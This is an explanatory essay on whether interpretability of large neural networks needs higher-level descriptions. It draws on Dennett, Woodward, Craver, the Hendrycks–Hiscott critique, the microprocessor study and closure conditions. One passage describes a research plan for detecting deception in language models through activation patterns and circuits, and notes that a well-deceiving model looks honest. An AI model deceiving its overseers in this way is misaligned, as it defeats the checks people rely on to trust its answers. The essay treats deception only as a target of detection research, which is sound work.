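# Higher-level descriptions of large neural networks: whether interpretability needs them and how to test them

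## What a level of description is, and what could make one real

A level of description is a set of variables and rules for describing a system at a given degree of detail. We can describe a glass of water as a collection of molecules or as a liquid with a temperature and a pressure, and both descriptions are correct. We can also describe a trained neural network at several levels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the internal parts and operations that cause it. They disagree about which level of description an explanation should use, and about whether the coarser descriptions correspond to anything in the network or only make it easier to talk about.

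Most of the networks in this debate are large language models, programs that continue a text. Such a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and transforms the lists using stored numbers called weights, which are the same for every text. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from text to text. After the last layer, the program outputs a probability for every possible next token.

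A network's weights start as random numbers, and a training procedure called backpropagation adjusts them to make the network more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. After training, the billions or trillions of weights still look random. Someone who has them can compute the model's next-token probabilities for any text without knowing why the model assigns those probabilities.

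Researchers therefore look for coarser descriptions. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a city or a programming language. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that researchers take to carry out one computation. An algorithm gives only the steps of a computation, such as adding 36 and 59 by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. A persona is coarser still. It is a stable character, such as a polite assistant that refuses dangerous requests, and a user can predict replies from it without considering the model's internals. The weights are the finest level only by convention, since they are stored on chips made of transistors, but few people expect transistors to explain why a model answers in French.

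### Coarse-graining

When a system is described at two levels, the finer one is the micro-level and the coarser one is the macro-level. The terms are relative, so circuits are a macro-level compared with activations and a micro-level compared with an algorithm. Coarse-graining is a many-to-one map from micro-states to macro-states.

A gas is the usual example. A micro-state of a gas with N molecules lists the position and velocity of each one, 6N numbers in all. The temperature is the molecules' average squared speed multiplied by a constant, so it doesn't depend on any other detail of the micro-state. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes this as a map from (v₁, …, v_N) to T. In a toy gas of four molecules, the average squared speed is 1 whether the speeds are 1, 1, 1 and 1 or 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the map puts these two very different micro-states into the same macro-state.

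Four molecules are too few for this to be much use. Rizi gives the range in which temperature applies as

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N),

where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the mean squared speed, and the units make Boltzmann's constant equal to one. For four molecules the fluctuation term is 50%. For 10²³ molecules it is about three parts in a trillion. The map is the same in both cases, but only in the large gas does the average stay sharp enough to support laws of its own.

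Many-to-one maps are easy to construct. Sorting the micro-states of a gas by whether molecule 17 is moving left gives a coarse-graining with two macro-states, but it has no physical significance. Rizi treats coarse-graining as a form of lossy data compression and asks whether a small set of macro-variables describes the phenomenon within a stated tolerance, and which map does so with the least distortion. The person asking has to specify both the phenomenon and the tolerance.

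### Parts, analyses and grains

People use the word "level" for largely unrelated things. In *Levels*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver recommends asking of each use what items it ranks, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level.

The sense he favours is levels of mechanisms, which are ranked by composition. One activity is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component of it, meaning a part in space and time that is also relevant to what the whole does. When a rat learns its way through a maze, for example, its hippocampus forms a map of the place. As part of that mapping, synapses between certain cells grow stronger, and as part of that strengthening, receptors of a particular type open. Levels of this kind are local. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampal activity it contributes to, but it makes no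 sense to ask whether it is higher or lower than a kidney. Similarly, a component of a neural network is at a lower level than the circuits it contributes to, but there need not be a single "circuit level" across the whole model.

David Marr, who studied vision, used "level" in a different sense when he distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level states what a system does and why, for example putting a list of names in order. The algorithmic level gives the procedure, which might be bubble sort or merge sort. The implementation level says what physically carries out the procedure, such as a laptop running Python or a person with a box of index cards. These levels are different descriptions of the same whole system, as Craver notes, so none is a part of another, and it would be odd to say that the algorithm causes the computation.

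Marr's levels fit the idea of coarse-graining. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing AI consciousness, by treating each level as a space of states. A map g sends every implementation state to an algorithmic state, grouping together all implementations that execute the same algorithm. A second map, h, groups together all algorithms that compute the same function. With g and h fixed, two systems in identical physical states must run the same algorithm and compute the same function. But because the maps are many-to-one, systems that compute the same function can run different algorithms, and systems that run the same algorithm can be in different physical states. On their account, this is all that multiple realisability (the same role filled by different realisers) means.

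The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on g and h being fixed. In Craver's example, a subtraction procedure performs division when its inputs are logarithms, because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms. The algorithm alone therefore does not determine the computation; someone must also specify what the inputs and outputs stand for. Similarly, g needs a rule for which physical states count as which symbols. The formalism also does not limit the number of levels. Chandaria and colleagues concede that coarse-graining privileges no particular set of levels and would permit a hundred. They admit a level only if some serious theory locates its subject there and the next coarser level cannot express the properties that theory needs. This is a sensible way to organise theories, but it tests existing theories rather than the system they describe.

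Interpretability research uses both composition and coarse-graining, often together. Researchers who say that a dozen components form the circuit for some task are making a claim about composition, which is wrong if components outside the dozen also matter. If they add that the circuit performs addition with carrying, they are also coarse-graining, and that description fails if it discards detail that matters within those components.

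### Two meanings of "emergence"

In discussions of levels, emergence means that a macro-level predicts or explains without the micro-level detail. Rizi similarly defines it as a many-to-one map from a micro-level theory to a macro-level theory that stays predictive after most of the detail is lost. Emergence in this sense can be explained. In Craver's example, two toothpicks laid crosswise can work as a lever, which neither can do alone, and their arrangement explains why. Craver reserves the term "spooky emergence" for supposed higher-level properties that the parts and their organisation cannot explain, and he suspects that the idea is incoherent.

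The word has a second use in work on language models. CSET traces its spread to a 2022 paper, mainly by researchers then at Google, which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper was concerned with abilities that appear suddenly and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Three-digit addition was a common example. In 2023 researchers at Stanford replied that the jumps came from scoring answers as wholly right or wholly wrong. For example, if a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the all-or-nothing score rises from 0.13 to 0.73. CSET adds that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, and that researchers devised the smoother measures only after they had seen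 the jumps.

That argument is about how abilities change across many models of different sizes, whereas emergence of a description is about whether a coarser account of a single model works. A small network can have an excellent macro-level description without any surprising abilities, and a large one can suddenly acquire an ability for which no tidy coarse account exists. The two kinds of emergence are easy to confuse. Rizi's own paper likens abilities that appear at scale to temperature, which becomes meaningful only with many molecules.

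### Tests for a real level

If almost any grouping of micro-states counts as a coarse-graining, we need a further test to distinguish temperature from the position of molecule 17. Philosophers have proposed several informal tests, and later formal work mostly makes them more precise.

The best-known criterion is compression. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes a picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray errors, one can instead send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …", which is much shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot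 list, and at that point no pattern remains.

His larger example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. This rule is enough to predict everything that happens, and nothing in the grid is hidden. Yet anyone who watches for a while starts to talk about gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally although no cell moves, and about eaters that destroy them. In principle, one can build a universal computer from such pieces, in a self-reproducing version of about 10¹³ cells, and have it play chess. An observer who realises what the computer is doing can predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. These predictions will sometimes be wrong,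 since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. A language model is similar in that its lowest level is fully visible but, for most purposes, unreadable.

Dennett's test is permissive enough that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict a woman's behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs. Both do far better than chance, and each treats his errors as noise. They can disagree even about whether she will kill herself, and Dennett argues that after the event there may still be no deeper fact that makes one account the true one. He accepts this result, but an interpretability researcher who wants to find *the* algorithm inside a network has less reason to.

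Compressing behaviour also doesn't settle what produced it. Dennett shows that a different process, which sharpens blurred blobs of dots, yields nearly the same bars, and he thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference. Ignoring it is less rational if the question is how the bars came about. The criterion also needs more technical work. Manolo Martínez and a co-author restate it in terms of conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the data given some other information. They remark that philosophers still have a very imperfect grasp of what makes a pattern real.

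The philosopher of science James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, asks for something stricter, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the outcome to explain, X the macro-variables and Y the micro-variables. Then Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things hold:

- changing X by intervention changes E, at least for some values;
- changing Y by intervention changes E, at least for some values;
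- once X is held at a given value, no further change in Y compatible with that value makes any difference to E.

In the gas, X is temperature and the other thermodynamic variables, Y is the state of all the molecules, and E is the large-scale behaviour of the gas. Woodward's last condition demands more than multiple realisability, which requires only that some different micro-states yield the same macro-state. He requires that *every* variation within the macro-state make no difference to E. A macro-level is closed if its future depends only on its own variables. Closure is much the same requirement, with the macro-level's next state in place of E.

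Woodward presents this as a limiting case, and says that even the gas does not quite meet it. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for partial autonomy, where some lower-level details matter and others do not. Whether the condition holds also depends on the choice of E. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, the exact shade is irrelevant to its pecking but highly relevant to someone matching paint.

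A more awkward objection is that Woodward's approach can favour explanations so high-level that they are close to vacuous (Franklin-Hall 2016, *High Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*). Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or stimulates it. We could then define a single variable that is true whenever the target is red, there is tickling, or there is stimulation. Given that variable, nothing else makes a difference to pecking, yet it explains hardly anything. Woodward replies that it lumps together three distinct variables. An experimenter can set each one separately, and a blindfold would stop colour from affecting pecking but leave the effect of tickling intact. The lumped variable cannot represent this difference. The reply works for the pigeon because we already know which causes are separate, but Woodward offers no general account of when to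 merge variables. Researchers studying a network don't start with a list of its natural variables, so deciding which ones to merge is most of the problem.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, argued that we should believe something is real to the extent that independent methods detect it, because unrelated methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. He called this robustness. Physicists came to accept atoms partly because many unrelated experiments gave about the same number of molecules in a mole. According to Craver, Wimsatt also conjectured that levels are sizes at which regularity and predictability peak, and that most causes and laws operate within one level. Craver says that nobody has tested this and that it is hard to say how to measure predictability. He also notes that things of very different sizes can affect each other, such as a five-millimetre louse and the thirteen-metre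 whale it lives on. Robustness is better supported than this conjecture, but agreement between methods counts only to the extent that they are independent. If two techniques both search the same activations for directions, both will find directions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the directions are real.

The remaining test is manipulation, which means changing the macro-variable and seeing whether the predicted effect follows. In Woodward's minimal definition, X causes Y if some intervention that changes the value of X would change the value of Y. Dennett uses the same idea when he denies that beliefs are by-products of the brain with no effects of their own. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. He also claims that anyone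 who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. That does not hold in general, because a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

Coarse variables are difficult to manipulate because, as Craver observes, nobody can change a property of a whole without also changing the parts that realise it. Warming a gas means speeding up its molecules, and there are endless ways to do that. Woodward's minimal definition requires only that some intervention on X change Y. His stronger version requires that all interventions making the same change to X have the same effect on Y. Changing a target from scarlet to "not scarlet" fails this stronger requirement, because the pigeon still pecks if the new colour is crimson but not if it is green. A macro-variable is a poor candidate for a real one if its effects depend on how the experimenter changed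 it. Causal abstraction makes this idea a formal test by defining a relation between two causal models in which intervening on the coarse one matches intervening on the fine one.

### Real, or only useful

Dennett's paper is about beliefs, but the positions it sets out apply to personas and algorithms with little change. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and replace talk of beliefs. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only for the observer. Donald Davidson thought beliefs were real and that rival interpretations of a person were as harmless as the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett defends a "mild realism" on the grounds that people who bet on their neighbours' behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them do well,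 whereas nobody has grown rich by betting on astrology. Against Churchland, he argues that a finer description may predict more and still be too cumbersome for anyone to want.

A persona in a language model is real by Dennett's standard if it provides a simple way to predict the model's replies. Fodor's standard also requires it to correspond to something in the activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to find the internal causes of behaviour, so they have to accept at least part of Fodor's standard for personas, whatever standard they accept for beliefs.

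Another dispute is whether higher-level explanations are preferable only because of human limits. Everyone agrees that people need economics because they cannot compute the stock market from particle physics. Franklin-Hall and another critic, Brad Weslake, argue that on Woodward's principles there would be no reason to prefer the higher-level explanation if the physics were complete and calculation were unlimited, because we could always use the physics to answer more questions about how things could have gone differently. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show what depends on what, and that it is not enough for a derivation to exist in principle. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet in the mid-1950s he still said that he did not understand superconductivity. The explanation came when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer worked out which factors it depends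 on.

Woodward argues that where conditional irrelevance holds, the upper-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one, but he does not argue that it is better. He grants that our limitations determine which explanations we can write down. He prefers a "very deflationary" reading of levels, in which talking about levels only means making local claims about what is irrelevant given what else. Rizi similarly holds that what seems emergent to people depends on their knowledge and tools, but that emergent behaviour can have signatures anyone can measure.

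The same distinction between choice and fact seems right for networks. A researcher chooses the behaviour to explain, the error she will tolerate and the macro-variables to try. Given those choices, whether the remaining detail in the activations makes a difference to that behaviour is a matter of fact, and she can be wrong about it.

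## The argument that large networks need higher-level descriptions

People who want interpretability research to start from higher levels usually compare large networks with weather, brains and economies. Their argument has four premises:

1. A large network has an enormous number of parts that interact weakly.
2. Scientists understand other systems of this kind through macro-variables.
3. Anyone who has a network's weights has a complete micro-description of it, and still does not understand it.
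4. An explanation that a person can hold in mind has to leave out most of the detail.

Proponents of this argument conclude that understanding a large network requires a higher-level description. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott put this most bluntly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They add that mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing in over a decade, and that we should plan on the assumption that it will not work. A month earlier, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more optimistic. He expected mechanistic work to yield an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years.

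### Many parts with weak connections

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe today's AI models as complex systems, in which countless weak, nonlinear connections join huge numbers of components. They point out that removing entire layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. This is encouraging for coarse descriptions because it means that a lot of detail has little effect on a lot of behaviour, but it doesn't show which variables the surviving behaviour depends on.

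A gas has a temperature partly because its molecules are alike. Swapping two molecules leaves the gas unchanged, whereas swapping two weights in a network generally changes what it computes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as gases and crystals, complicated behaviour comes from many near-identical parts that follow simple rules. Knowledge-in systems include brains, economies and language models, where learning or evolution has adjusted every part individually to fit a complicated environment.

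A knowledge-in system can still have a macro-level. Birds in a flock keep their distance, match their neighbours' direction and stay together, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But having many parts doesn't guarantee a macro-level. Krakauer and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a trained system has internal variables for every variable in its environment, so it neither contains nor needs a coarse-grained model. They also cite Anthropic researchers who found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seemed to describe a language model's mechanisms faithfully. That model may have macro-variables that nobody had yet found, or it may have none, and we can't tell which from the number of its parts.

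### What the analogies support

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying AI through higher-level descriptions, much as meteorologists study the atmosphere without tracing every molecule and most psychologists explain a person's behaviour without adding up the contribution of each neuron. They also argue that people cannot explain their own decisions. For example, a driver often cannot say why they picked one parking spot over the one beside it, because too many subconscious factors played a part. Hendrycks and Hiscott think a step-by-step account of a frontier model's reasoning is probably out of reach for the same reason.

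In the weather example, meteorologists can ignore molecules because fluid dynamics is a good higher-level description, but researchers who study networks have no comparable equations. The analogy is therefore a reason to look for macro-variables in networks, but it does not show that they exist. The parking example fits the conclusion less well, because reasons and preferences are the higher-level description of a driver, and in this case they fail to explain the choice.

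The analogies also make mechanistic research sound more fine-grained than it is. Nobody in the field proposes to explain a model one multiplication at a time. Amodei describes features for concepts such as music that expresses discontent, and a circuit in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". This is closer to cell biology than to tracking molecules. But he reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he suspects that even a small model has a billion or more. No one could go through a list that long, so researchers who work on features also have a reason to want coarser descriptions.

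He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a more moderate case. They repeat David Marr's advice that someone interested in bird flight should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. They add that nobody could discover the flocking rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbours" by studying an individual bird. That is true of a bird on its own, but someone who watched a single bird in a flock could find the rule, because each bird follows it individually. Krakauer and colleagues likewise list alignment as the local mechanism and the flock's avoidance of obstacles as the global property. The example shows only that we need to study parts in context.

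He and colleagues want to keep low-level work, because they hold that no level of analysis is sufficient alone and that each constrains the others. Knowing what task a system performs narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its hardware rules out some algorithms. Their example is deception by language models. Researchers would first define which behaviour counts as deceptive and measure it while varying the prompts and the training data. They would then look for activation patterns that separate deceptive answers from honest ones, and check whether the model uses one algorithm for all kinds of deception or several. Finally, they would trace the circuits that track the true state of the world and what the user believes, and revise the proposed algorithm if the circuits don't fit it.

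This is a plan rather than an experiment, but it illustrates why the levels depend on each other. A search for "deception circuits" cannot start without some account of what deception is. Behaviour alone is also poor evidence, because a model that deceives well looks honest. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

Krakauer and colleagues are stricter about what would show that a language model has a macro-level. At a minimum, they require coarse-grained variables that explain or predict its behaviour while "screening off" the weights and activations, which is much the same demand as Woodward's conditional irrelevance. They also list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where the word "emergence" applies:

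- adding more generic parts produces a new organisation that has a shorter description;
- the system reorganises abruptly when some control variable changes;
- the system itself makes use of compressed representations;
- it develops a new internal alphabet for encoding regularities;
- abilities that it acquired on one task carry over to different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence for language models is suggestive but incomplete. One of their examples is a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, whose activations turned out to contain a representation of the board. They note that another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. They argue that outward behaviour alone can never establish emergence in a knowledge-in system, because training may have programmed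 that behaviour in, and that researchers also have to look inside the system and find the local mechanism.

If they are right, anyone who claims to have found a higher level in a network needs low-level work to support the claim. Low-level work may also be how people find higher levels, though not always. Engineers and physicists, for example, worked out thermodynamics before they had a good theory of molecules.

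### Complete access to a microprocessor

The third premise is the best supported. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares an interpretability researcher to a physicist who can see and move every atom. The researcher knows the weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any number inside the network, but still doesn't know why the network behaves as it does. Similarly, in neuroscience, He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

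Jonas and Kording (2017) turned this into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could check their results because people already know how the chip works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of a few registers or sends them through an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

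Jonas and Kording first imitated brain lesions by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped exactly one game. These transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which one game needed while starting up and the others did not, but a careless researcher could conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it.

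The coarse methods in the study also failed, although people often cite it as evidence against low-level methods. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, much as a brain scan does. The averages had rhythms that resembled those of a real brain but revealed almost nothing about the computation. They then tested which regions' past activity helped to predict the activity of others. The test correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important,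 but finding them does not explain how a processor works.

The study therefore supports the claim that complete data and standard analyses can fail to produce understanding. It does not support the claim that coarser variables are better in themselves, because the regional averages were coarse and still useless. The analyses lacked the right coarse variables, such as "register" and "adder". Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have helped most obviously, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. Better experiments would also have helped, because the lesions would have been far more informative if the researchers had controlled which instruction the chip was executing at each moment.

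The result may not transfer directly to neural networks. A small team designed the 6502 as a hierarchy of modules, so it had a good higher-level description from the start, and nobody designed the insides of a language model that way. The chip was therefore an easier target, which makes the failure more serious, but results from it cannot show whether networks have such a hierarchy. Researchers can also do more with a network than disable one part at a time. They can replace its activations on one input with those from another, which He and colleagues note is often technically infeasible in brains. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from processors to brains.

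The chip is also relevant to the first premise. Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, as expected in a system of many weakly interacting parts, but almost half of the transistors were individually indispensable. The description in terms of registers and adders is excellent as long as every transistor works, but if one sticks, the effect may depend heavily on which one it is.

### Short explanations and rare cases

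Hendrycks and Hiscott support the fourth premise by comparing file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in short-term memory takes up less than a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of the size. If such a paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

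This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of everything a model does, but few people expect one. Explaining a particular behaviour requires less. A paragraph can teach a student how the 6502 chip adds two numbers without implying that the chip needs fewer transistors, because the paragraph leaves out the parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers also understand many systems that no single engineer can hold in mind, by dividing them up and writing them down. The limit on length applies to every kind of explanation. A persona described in a paragraph leaves out at least as much as a circuit diagram does, so the file sizes give no reason to prefer one over the other.

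Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle the long tail of cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise there. An interpretation that keeps the main features and drops the tail would therefore be least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. They give examples from mechanistic research. In a 2021 paper, researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that were involved in one task, and those parts accounted for the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

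The objection is good, but it counts at least as much against macro-variables, which discard more detail. If a macro-variable correctly predicts a model's response to 99.99% of requests, and the model receives ten million requests a day, the prediction is wrong a thousand times a day. People trying to misuse the model will search for those requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity spread over many neurons and which Hendrycks's own group uses. They do not explain why such a pattern would preserve the exceptions that a circuit loses.

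A coarse variable could do better if many unusual inputs lead to harm through the same internal state, because someone monitoring that state would catch inputs that nobody anticipated. Whether a given model works this way has to be tested, and low average error on ordinary inputs is not enough to show it.

How much the rare cases matter depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a very precise explanation, while a less precise one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

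### Explanations that the network already contains

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that it is only an assumption that a model reasons by processes a person could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to explain what this assumption means and why one might accept it. In their view, a network that performs well on new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They think researchers should extract this explanation rather than settle for one that merely fits the outputs.

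This gives them a stricter standard than getting the outputs right. Let M be the model, D a set of inputs and E a proposed explanation in the form of an algorithm. E is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that for inputs in D

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

where sᵢ is the intermediate state that E gives for layer i and xᵢ is the model's activations there. If a model ran merge sort, an explanation that named bubble sort would get every output right and fail this test. The definition leaves one thing open that matters a lot for higher levels. A coarse explanation has far fewer variables than a layer has activations, so comparing the two requires a rule for which activations stand for which variable, and the definition does not supply one.

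They also propose four requirements for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It has to concern the model itself, not the surrounding software. It has to refer to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this requirement because the cause it names, the aether, does not exist. It has to give the causal steps without gaps, so "all metals expand when heated" does not qualify, but an account of atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart does. Finally, it has to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

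These requirements are useful for judging any higher-level description. If someone says that a model has a cautious persona but attributes every reckless answer to an unusual prompt, the claim is not falsifiable, because no answer could count against it. If the persona only summarises the model's replies, it isn't causal either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think descriptions that fail their requirements may still be useful, but they don't count them as mechanistic interpretability.

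Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something to extract from networks mainly because of an old argument about science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They argue that networks, likewise, could hardly predict new data so well unless their internal structure roughly matched the structure of the world. This is some evidence that the structure is there, but it leaves open whether people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics. It may also use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which no human could grasp. Explanatory optimism is their name for the conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant. They offer no argument for it, but say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Top-down approaches face the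 same problem, since a network's macro-variables need not be ones that humans have words for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that neural networks illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism. They look for explanations at the level of algorithms because researchers already know the underlying arithmetic. They worry that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, but they consider this problem surmountable.

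### Helpful or necessary

Higher-level descriptions are helpful if they let people predict or control a network with less work. They are necessary only if people cannot reach the same understanding without them. Krakauer and colleagues mostly give reasons to think they are helpful. Engineers avoid an enormous amount of work by building bridges without quantum mechanics, and reducing work in this way is a good enough reason to look for macro-variables in networks.

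Practically everyone agrees that people need descriptions coarser than weights, and the microprocessor study is good evidence for that. But features and circuits are already coarser than weights. To justify giving up on mechanistic work, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to show that people also need descriptions coarser than features and circuits, and their premises don't establish this.

The essay relies on the field's track record up to May 2025, part of which is damaging to bottom-up methods. Sparse autoencoders, a leading method for finding features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Other parts of the record, such as the failures of saliency maps, matter less. These maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence a decision, and they often look much the same after someone replaces the weights in a model's layers with random numbers.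 That is a serious defect, but it is weaker evidence against bottom-up methods because saliency maps never described an internal mechanism. The essay also does not put top-down methods through the tests that the bottom-up methods failed, so it cannot show that they would have passed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that many products combine a model with tools, search procedures or other models, so a product's behaviour may depend on things that no description of a single model contains. A description of the whole product covers more, but it is not necessarily less detailed, since it could still list every activation in every model.

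To show that a coarser level is necessary, researchers would have to find a behaviour that a macro-variable explains but that features and circuits cannot explain at a workable length. The macro-variable would also have to screen off the activations, as Krakauer and colleagues require.

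## Closure: when a higher level predicts itself without the details below

A higher level is closed if we can predict its future from that level alone as well as we could with the lower-level details added. This condition has an exact mathematical form, so in principle we can check whether a proposed higher level of a network meets it.

The simplest case is a deterministic system. Let φ be the rule that takes each micro-state x to the next one, and let π be the coarse-graining. We can find the next macro-state by running the system for one step and then coarse-graining, which gives π(φ(x)). Closure requires a second rule, ψ, which acts on macro-states alone and gives the same answer:

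π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every x.

Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, reserve the word "level" for descriptions that pass this test at least approximately, and use "scale" for a mere change of resolution. Averaging a network's activations in blocks of ten always gives a coarser scale, but it gives a level only if the block averages determine the next ones.

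### A four-state example

Closure also makes sense for systems that involve chance. In a Markov chain, the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next state. Take a chain with four states, and group states 1 and 2 as A and states 3 and 4 as B:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to A in total | to B in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
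| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

States 1 and 2 differ in all four of their transition probabilities, but from either one the system is in A at the next step with probability 0.8. From either state in B, that probability is 0.3. Predicting whether the system will be in A or B therefore only requires knowing which of the two it is in now. For example, if the system is in A now, the probability that it is in A two steps later is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, whether it started in state 1 or state 2.

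A chain that stays Markov under a grouping in this way is called lumpable. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved the general condition, which Atay and colleagues restate: all states in the same group must have the same total probability of moving into any given group.

If row two changes to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3), the system stays in A with probability 0.4 from state 2 but still 0.8 from state 1. In the long run, state 1 accounts for about 62% of the system's time in A, so the average probability of staying in A is 0.65, which is wrong for both states. At the macro level, the probability of staying in A now also depends on where the system was one step earlier. It is 0.66 if the system was in B and 0.64 if it was already in A, because the previous step affects which of A's two states the system is likely to be in.

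Splitting A into its two states and keeping B whole does not restore closure, because state 3 moves to state 1 with probability 0.1 and state 4 does so with probability 0.25. B therefore has to split as well. Changing one row has left the full list of four states as the only closed description that still distinguishes A from B.

### Two ways to predict the macro-future

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) extend closure to the many processes that have a longer memory than a Markov chain, taking software as their model. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the value of c depends only on the values of a and b, not on any other detail of the transistors that hold them. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a natural system runs something like software when it has a macro-level self-contained in this way.

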